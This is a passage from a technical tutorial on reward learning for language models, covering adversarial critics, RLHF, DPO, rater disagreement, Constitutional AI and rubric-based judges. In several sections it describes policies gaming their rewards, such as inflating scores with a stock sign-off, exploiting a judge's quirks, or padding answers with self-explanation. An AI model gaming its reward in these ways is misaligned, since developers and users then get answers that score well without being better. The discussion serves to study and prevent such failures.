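Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Every explanation has to produce the letters, so none can be much shorter than a description of how she writes. Each of the three odd explanations adds only a few lines of code to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible one also has to specify when she resorts to clichés and how much they fall short of what she wanted.

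Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step from the complexity of human biases, but they don't prove it. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing an explanation adds very little to its length. The explanation that a writer wants to hurt the bereaved and fails in just the right way is therefore almost as short as the explanation that she wants to comfort them. Watching her write more letters wouldn't help the learner choose between the two, because the argument already assumes that it can predict every letter.

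People nevertheless routinely distinguish each other's goals from their mistakes, and often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer has to supply some assumptions too. The developer might assume that a phrase the writer crossed out was a mistake, or that she is better at judging finished letters than at writing first drafts. Training a critic only to recognise expert answers also builds in a crude assumption, because the critic then scores a writer's habits as though she wanted exactly the words she wrote.

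### Scoring the sign-off

Suppose 90% of the experts' condolence letters end "With deepest sympathy" and 30% of the policy's letters do. If this is the only difference the critic has learned to detect, the optimal score is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 for a letter with the sign-off and 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125 for a letter without it. A string of clichés with the sign-off therefore gets six times the reward of a warm letter that ends "Yours, Anna".

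If only one letter in a group of four has the sign-off, GRPO favours it as strongly as it would favour the only correct sum in a group of four, because the update does not account for how trivial the difference is.

A developer can test for the problem by adding the sign-off to a poor letter and seeing whether the score jumps. It also shows up during training, when the reward climbs quickly while readers see no improvement.

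The cue becomes less useful to the critic as the policy adopts it. When 60% of the policy's letters have the sign-off, the two scores are 0.6 and 0.2. At 90%, both are 0.5, and the critic needs a different cue to tell the letters apart. Bou and colleagues suggest that this can work as a curriculum, in which the policy matches the superficial features first and the critic then has to learn deeper ones. They point out that progress depends on the critic's ability and on how hard it is to infer the deeper properties from examples.

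Their evidence is that larger critics and longer training produced better policies. Much of it comes from multiplication, Countdown and chemical formulae, where answers can vary little in style, so it is better evidence that a critic can learn a task than that it will stop relying on surface cues when there are many. Expert letters may differ from the policy's in hundreds of small ways, and training could end while the critic still relies on those differences rather than on what would comfort a reader.

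The curriculum also requires a critic that keeps learning. A frozen critic would keep giving 0.75 and 0.125 until every letter had the sign-off.

An easier precaution is to fine-tune the policy on the experts' letters first, as Sun and van der Schaar did. Supervised fine-tuning copies common phrases well, so the policy might already use the sign-off about 90% of the time when critic training begins.

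### Training that never settles

In the same example, suppose a large update takes the policy past 90%, so that 99% of its letters have the sign-off. The optimal critic now gives those letters 0.48 and the 1% without it 0.91. If the next update overshoots and only 1% have the sign-off, the scores become 0.99 with it and 0.09 without. The policy can swing back and forth like this indefinitely without its letters getting any better.

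This is more likely when the critic loses its ability to detect tricks the policy used earlier. Mixing the policy's older letters into the critic's training data helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. If half of the policy's letters in that data come from the start of training, when 30% had the sign-off, and half come from a later stage, when 99% had it, the critic scores a letter 0.58 with the sign-off and 0.22 without it. The policy doesn't swing back, but it still earns more for using a phrase it already overuses.

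A critic can also become so good at recognizing the policy's letters that it scores all of them near zero. The tiny differences between those scores may be noise, but GRPO still turns them into full-sized updates to the policy. Bou and colleagues tried to keep the critic from becoming this accurate by skipping some of the critic's updates.

The opposite problem arises when the policy's answers get close to the experts' and a critic that is given one answer at a time cannot reliably tell them apart. GRPO then makes answers more or less likely at random, with updates as large as those for right and wrong answers to arithmetic problems. This can make a good policy worse. Cai and colleagues found training with such a critic unstable, so their critic compares two answers and can rate them as tied.

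The critic's accuracy helps to tell these problems apart. Accuracy near 100% means that the critic is distinguishing the policy's letters from the experts' too easily, and large swings suggest that it is forgetting. Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the policy has matched the experts or that the critic is too weak to detect the remaining differences. Training a larger critic from scratch on the same letters would help to settle which. If the new critic easily tells the policy's letters from the experts', the old one was too weak.

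### The expert as a ceiling

Imitation copies the experts' mistakes too. Suppose 20% of the experts' letters tell the family that the dead man is "in a better place", which some families find hurtful, but only 5% of the policy's letters say this. The optimal critic scores letters with the phrase at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8 and the others at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95) = 0.46. The reward therefore trains the policy to use the phrase more often, even though the policy was already better than the experts in this respect.

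The result is different if a developer keeps AIRL's learned function f and trains a new policy to maximise it. If letters are divided only by whether they contain the phrase, f converges to log 0.2 = −1.61 for letters with it and log 0.8 = −0.22 for letters without it, so the new policy would avoid the phrase. Maximising f therefore removes mistakes that only a minority of experts make, but if most experts used the phrase, f would be higher for letters that contain it.

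Avoiding a shared mistake requires information about quality that the demonstrations lack. T-REX, a method from 2019, used a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. It treated the ranking as a set of comparisons and learned a reward by applying the Boltzmann rule to pairs of demonstrations. Such a reward can extrapolate beyond the best demonstration. If the worst of three letters has four clichés, the middle one has two and the best has one, a letter with none should score higher than all three. But the reward can also extrapolate the wrong trend. If the better letters are also shorter, it may favour a two-line letter.

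Kim and colleagues note two further limits of ranking. Existing theory gives conditions under which the policy will beat its demonstrators, but it doesn't guarantee recovering the rewards under which an ideal expert would be optimal. Ranking also requires one demonstrator to be better than another, so it doesn't help when two are equally good but have different specialities.

Their own method sets a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible reward, and it doesn't need a ranking. They prove two bounds on how badly an ideal expert could do under any reward the method keeps. The simpler bound adds the distance between a mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour and the ideal expert's behaviour to the average limit for that mixture. It is useful only if the mixture comes close to ideal behaviour.

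The other bound can hold even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, but it requires demonstrators varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would make at least one of them fall short of optimal by more than her limit. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which ranking-based estimates stay wrong by a fixed amount while the simpler bound for their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

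Both bounds assume that the limits are right. If the developer says that a writer falls at most 0.1 short and she actually falls 0.3 short, the method rules out the true reward. A higher limit is safer but rules out fewer rewards. Limits and rankings are both what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, since someone has to judge how good the experts are before the learner can separate their goals from their mistakes.

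### When only the policy is wanted

A developer who plans to delete the reward after training can ignore most of the ambiguity, because it doesn't matter which of several rewards they used if all of them lead to the same policy. Fu and colleagues found that GAIL, whose critic is useless after training, did about as well as AIRL at plain imitation and fell behind only when the environment changed.

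A wrong model of the expert also matters less when the goal is imitation, because, as Skalse and Abate point out, imitation doesn't require the expert's true intentions. A policy can reproduce a writer's letters whether or not she meant to use clichés. Her intentions do matter when the developer wants the letters she was trying to write.

Surface cues and unstable training matter just as much as before, because they affect the policy directly. Deleting the critic doesn't remove a habit that the policy learned from it. Instability is easier to manage, because a developer can save copies of the policy throughout training and keep the best one. Choosing the best copy requires a measure of quality other than the critic, because the critic's scores at different stages aren't comparable.

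The expert's mistakes matter only if the policy is supposed to do better than the expert. For routine letters, matching a competent professional may be enough. A developer who wants more needs other evidence, and the most direct source is people's judgments of the letters the policy writes.

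## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a policy on people's judgments of its own answers. A developer repeats five steps:

1. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask people which answer they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
4. Use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's predicted reward, minus a KL penalty.
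5. Sample answers from the new policy, collect fresh comparisons and update the reward model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward could be learned from a practical number of human comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, without writing a reward for backflips.

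The fifth step mattered because, when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so rallies went on indefinitely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT on some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts. Contractors then preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

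### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and a rationality of 1. If two condolence letters have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If their scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring letter 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time.

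Training minimises the same kind of loss that Ye and colleagues used for their critic:

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer).

Suppose the reward model scores letter A two points above letter B. If a rater prefers A, the loss is 0.13, and if she prefers B, it is 2.13. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the letter she rejected. It is therefore 0.12 if she prefers A and 0.88 if she prefers B, so a preference for B changes the scores about seven times as much. If 88 of 100 raters prefer A, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at two points.

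A label that contradicts the reward model's prediction may just be a mistake. When the predicted rewards differ by 5, it takes 148 expected labels to offset the gradient from one wrong click. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the wrong click's gradient from 0.99 to 0.11.

Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking each contractor to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but they overlap heavily because each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt in one update.

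### Why only differences count

Comparisons can't reveal the overall level of the scores for a prompt, because scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choice as scores of 103 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this level also doesn't affect which policy is best under a KL penalty.

This means that scores for different prompts aren't comparable, which is also true of rewards learned from demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but applying the same shift to every prompt can't make scores comparable between prompts.

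### The best policy under a KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over every possible answer y, π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of the penalty. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

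r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) − β + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β.

Suppose the starting model writes a stock letter 90% of the time and a warm letter 10% of the time, and the warm letter's reward is one point higher. The best policy writes the warm letter 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. A letter that the starting model would never write still has a probability of zero, however high its reward.

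A developer can't compute the optimal policy directly from the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by sampling answers and updating the policy with an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing Z. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + β log Z.

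The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

−log σ(β log(π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(other) ÷ π₀(other))).

The only models in this loss are the policy and the starting model. Minimising it on a fixed set of comparisons is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The policy is in effect its own reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model.

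With β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires the odds between two letters to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But if each letter has 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly over all 400, each token's probability changes by only about 2.5%.

DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF with PPO. *PILAF* (2025) points out that PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a model that predicts the expected reward. DPO needs only the policy and the starting model, and it doesn't sample answers during training.

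One drawback is that the loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred letter becomes half as likely and the other becomes an eighth as likely, the loss falls, even though the policy now writes both letters less often and letters that nobody compared more often.

### When a separate reward model helps

In theory, RLHF's separate reward model shouldn't give it an advantage over DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the two methods find the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum. A reward model trained on the comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do.

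In their experiments, however, training with a reward model worked better. They trained models to summarise posts with offline and online versions of DPO, using the same human comparisons, starting model and loss for both. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries to be better. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human labels.

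Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations and found the least evidence against the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. Ouyang and colleagues likewise used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

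In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) explain why DPO's task is harder. A reward model scores a letter once it is complete, whereas a policy's probabilities at each token have to reflect how well the letter is likely to turn out. They prove that DPO can need many more comparisons as a result. Suppose an answer has 1,000 features but only 10 affect its quality. In their example, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to 10 × log 1,000 ÷ n, or 69 ÷ n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to 1,000 ÷ n. The proof covers only two-token answers and an estimator designed for cases where few features matter. But in tests with a 774-million-parameter model, a separate reward model also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when comparisons were scarce.

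The advantage can shift to DPO. Shi and colleagues show that this happens when the reward model is too weak to represent what people want but the policy isn't, because RLHF then optimises the wrong reward.

DPO can also fail with unlimited, accurate data if the policy isn't flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

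Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ. With β = 2, θ settles near 0.5, and the policy writes A 51% of the time, B 19% and C 31%. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. A separate reward model could still learn that B is best from the few other comparisons, and optimising that reward would lower θ. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers but far more possible answers, so the same conflict can arise on a smaller scale.

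### Fresh answers matter more than the formula

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on open-ended requests from real chatbot users. The experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter model and used an existing reward model to score answers, so no people labelled pairs. Offline DPO used answers sampled before training, while online DPO sampled new answers at every step. GPT-4o judged the results on two chat benchmarks.

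| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO each did best on one benchmark, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Since every method used the same reward model, the benefit came from scoring the policy's latest answers. Online DPO loses much of DPO's convenience because something has to judge new answers throughout training.

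Changing the DPO loss seems to matter less. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 20 versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than the original. One of them, SimPO, was significantly worse at that size but came first in a smaller comparison at 7 billion parameters. These tests used school mathematics, so they are weak evidence about writing.

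DPO is a sensible starting point for a developer with a fixed set of comparisons and little compute. If the developer can keep judging new answers during training, the evidence favours doing so, whether they use DPO or GRPO.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels are expensive, so it helps to choose the pairs whose labels will be most informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a label gives about the gap between two answers' scores is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first answer. This product is 0.25 when the scores are equal and 0.10 when they differ by 2. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore recommends labelling pairs with nearly equal scores.

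But two letters can have nearly the same score for different reasons. If they differ only by a comma, comparing them teaches the reward model almost nothing. Two very different letters may score the same because they are equally good or because the model hasn't learned which is better. A human comparison teaches the model much only in the last case.

Christiano and colleagues tried to find such cases by training three reward models and choosing the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each answer's quality and of how uncertain that estimate is, and uses both to select pairs.

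*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with an uncertainty-based method in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each, and found random selection hard to beat. The last step of the uncertainty-based method picks pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward, which is nearly the opposite of labelling near-ties. Theory doesn't settle whether selection methods help either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods from classical experimental design rely on approximations that researchers haven't fully tested for deep networks. Any selection method should therefore beat random choice on the developer's own task before the developer adopts it.

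### One rater or several

Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, to save money. Their contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair has a better answer and raters err independently, each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time.

Three labels on the same pair would then give about 0.70 bits of information, while one label on each of three pairs would give 1.07 bits in total. If disagreement is only error, labeling more pairs is better. Extra raters also can't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the reader (sycophancy).

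Reward models trained on some contractors' judgments predicted other contractors' choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But all the groups came from the same hiring process, and most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

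### When both raters are right

Raters sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because some of them made a mistake. Suppose 70% prefer a secular condolence letter and 30% prefer one that offers religious comfort. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the secular letter. If the starting model writes both equally often, the best policy with β = 1 writes the secular letter 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, the value Li used for DPO, it writes the secular letter 99.98% of the time, so the letter that 30% of raters prefer appears about once in 5,000 attempts.

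Pooling can also hide preferences altogether. Suppose three equal groups of people rank letters A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three letters the same score. Swamy and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry model is unreasonable for labels pooled across raters, although they use it for most of their analysis.

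*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common refinement that gives each rater j a separate reliability βⱼ, so the predicted probability that the rater chooses A over B becomes σ(βⱼ × (r(A) − r(B))). These reliabilities help to discount careless raters and to decide whom to ask next. But the model would also give a low reliability to a careful rater who often disagrees with the majority because of her religion, and her labels would count for less.

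Collecting several labels for at least a sample of pairs would show where people disagree. Asking raters for their reasons could then show whether the prompt lacks information. If raters don't know whether the family is religious, they have to guess, and adding that fact to the prompt may remove the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors couldn't see the context in which customers would use an answer.

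When people want different things even with full context, someone has to decide whose preferences count. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them, or training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. Training such models requires enough comparisons from each group. If the 30% in the example supply 30% of the labels, their reward model is trained on less than half as much data as the majority's.

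In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses the drawbacks of building one set of preferences into a model. RLHF improves results when the objective is stable and the reward matches it, but makes the model less adaptable when users have different aims. Gans's main result favours training the model without preferences and applying them afterwards, provided users can choose well among the options. That is hard for someone who has just lost a relative and would have to read several drafts to find the right letter.

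## Grading answers with rubrics and language-model judges

Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people can read. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. That makes about a million answers, which would take one person almost nine years of full-time work at one minute each.

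A reward model predicts which answers people would choose, but its predictions come without reasons, and changing what it rewards requires new labels. Developers can instead write down their criteria and have a language model judge answers against them, so that changing the criteria only requires editing a document. The document may be a short list of general principles or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that often covers only one prompt.

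### Feedback from written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The researchers then gave it a principle drawn at random and had it criticise and rewrite its answer, repeating this four times per prompt. SFT on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy.

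In the second stage, the policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a judge chose between them using another randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers became the label for that pair. These labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, were used to train an ordinary reward model, and the rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

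When the judge's probabilities are used as labels, they affect how far apart the reward model scores two answers. A label of 60% for one answer leads to a score gap of 0.41, and a label of 99% leads to a gap of 4.6. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

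Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. Part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that engaged with a request over equally harmless evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion. Correcting those labels would have required collecting them again, but a judge can be corrected by adding a new principle. When training went on too long, the policy became harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers.

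AI feedback has worked for other goals too. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a study of summaries and helpful dialogue in which people had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and models trained on human feedback. It also warns that a judge that consistently applies flawed principles will consistently pass on their flaws.

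In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution's list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasons. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write training data and to rank possible answers, and both can be used to train later models. The company argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for a rule to handle situations nobody anticipated, though it keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes behaviour. Rubrics, by contrast, set narrow criteria for a single prompt.

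### A checklist for each question

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and OpenAI's o3-mini to write rubrics for about 20,000 science questions. Each model received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without looking anything up. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

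One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric treats two criteria as essential: applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Explaining why the first dose is only a partial correction is important, and noting that the patient's results indicate severe acidosis is optional.

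During training, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

### Two ways to combine the marks

In the explicit method, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, then

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ.

Suppose a rubric for a condolence letter gives +5 for recalling something particular about the dead man, +3 for offering specific help and −2 for saying that he is "in a better place". A letter recalls his jokes, offers no help and avoids the phrase. To apply the formula, we first replace the negative criterion with a positive one, "avoids the phrase", with a weight of 2. The reward is (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. If the letter had used the phrase, the reward would be 0.5.

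If we count avoiding the phrase as meeting the criterion but leave the weight at −2, the letter scores (5 − 2) ÷ (5 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. Using the phrase would raise its score to 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, so the policy would learn to use it. This is an easy mistake to make, and one of the sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* pairs a "must not" criterion with a weight of −1. For training, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively and gave them a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

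A weighted sum also lets small merits make up for a serious failure. With those weights, an answer that recommends the full 780 milliequivalents could still earn over a third of the marks by applying the formula, using the patient's details and noting how severe the acidosis is. Yu and colleagues prevent this by setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. But GRPO then learns nothing from a prompt if every answer fails an essential criterion.

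In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. This avoids the need to choose numerical weights, but it also hides which criteria lowered an answer's score. The implicit method gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle, and leave the choice to the developer.

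### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. They tested the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The main alternative was training on a single overall score that a judge gave each answer without a rubric. Compared with this, the best rubric method achieved relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The gains over a judge that scored each answer by comparing it with the reference were smaller but consistent.

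In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single overall score | 23.9% |
| Single score, judge sees reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

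A reference or a rubric alone adds about eight points to the single-score result, and a rubric based on a reference adds twelve. So expert knowledge accounts for a good part of the improvement, and splitting that knowledge into criteria adds more.

HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it grades answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned that judge's quirks could score well without giving better advice. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but harder to explain this way, because those questions have known answers.

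Rubrics can also make smaller judges more useful. When the judge had 7 billion parameters, the trained policy scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. When the judge had 14 billion, the difference was only 0.1 points.

### Where the criteria come from

Gunjal and colleagues also tried grading every answer on whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful. This worked worse than writing a rubric for each question. General criteria can miss important differences between answers. For example, four condolence letters might all be clear and polite while only one says anything about the man who died. Bai and colleagues' general principles may have been enough because similar concerns come up in many harmful requests.

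The reference answer seems to matter more than who writes the rubric. Model-written rubrics based on references did about as well as human-written ones. Without references, rubrics written by GPT-4o produced a score of 34.2%, and those written by a 7-billion-parameter model produced 31.9%. Details of rubric design made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, which Gunjal and colleagues suggest is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

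A rubric based on a reference turns a demonstration into feedback. An expert answers a question once, and the resulting criteria can be used to grade any number of other answers. It is fairly clear what to take from an expert's answer about a medical dose, but not from an expert's condolence letter. If the letter mentions the dead man's fishing trips, a literal rubric would mark down another letter that recalls his jokes instead. The model writing the rubric is instructed to use the reference only as guidance, but it still has to identify which features made the reference good, as does a critic trained on expert letters.

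A model can also find criteria by comparing answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues use this method in *OpenRubrics* to identify both explicit constraints and less tangible qualities. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* instead derives rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and gives the judge supporting material that the policy never sees. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way earned 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics. It also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

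### Revising rubrics during training

A criterion stops affecting training once every answer meets it. If all the policy's letters recall something specific about the dead man, only the criteria for offering help and avoiding the phrase decide which letters the update favours. The policy may also develop a fault that no criterion covers, such as offering the same casserole in every letter.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys rubrics that change along with the model. Some criteria come from a record of past failures, and others from differences between candidate answers. For example, a developer could have a judge compare the policy's latest letters every few hundred steps and propose a criterion that separates the better ones from the worse. This is much like updating a critic, except that people can read the new criterion and reject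 it. But rewards from before and after a rubric change aren't comparable, so a rising reward doesn't show that the letters are improving.

Yu and colleagues adjust the scores instead of the criteria. In their example, a transcription with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9 for accuracy. If all the answers in a group pass a threshold, their method stretches the scores so the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This lets the policy keep learning from small differences, but it also magnifies noise in them.

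### Judging writing in pairs

It is hard to list the right criteria for grading stories before reading them. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) trained a judge that reads two pieces of writing, writes criteria suited to the request and to that pair, critiques both pieces, and scores each from 0 to 10.

Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons per prompt. Jia and colleagues instead pick one of the 16 at random as a temporary reference. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise, and they use this reward directly as the answer's advantage. If at least 13 of the 16 rewards are the same, the reference was probably unusually good or bad, so they drop the prompt. The reference improves with the current policy because it is drawn from it, but a middling answer's reward depends on which reference was picked.

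They compared this with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, starting both times from a 32-billion-parameter model with no prior fine-tuning.

| Training | WritingBench, a public benchmark | Jia and colleagues' test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy trained on the ordinary reward model scored highest on WritingBench even though many of its answers had become unreadable. On average, 22% of its text was unnecessary explanation of its own work, compared with 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise judge. The scores in the second column are more believable, but they also come from a reward model, which Jia and colleagues trained on human preferences for the test prompts.

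People evaluated a second pair of policies, which started from a model already fine-tuned for writing. On 166 prompts, the policy trained with the pairwise judge beat its starting model 47 times, lost 13 times and tied the rest. Against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, it won 28 times and lost 18, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so we can't tell which of them helped.

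Oddly, the pairwise judge was worse than the ordinary reward model at predicting which of two pieces of creative writing people preferred (57.5% correct, against 64.7%). Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge will train a policy.

### Training the judge

A judge can learn by RLVR even when the task it judges has no verifier, because human preferences can serve as the answer key. Jia and colleagues rewarded their judge for giving the higher score to the text that people had preferred. They began with examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose the first text in a pair about 60% of the time. To counter this bias, they showed Claude each pair in both orders and kept only the half that it judged correctly both times.

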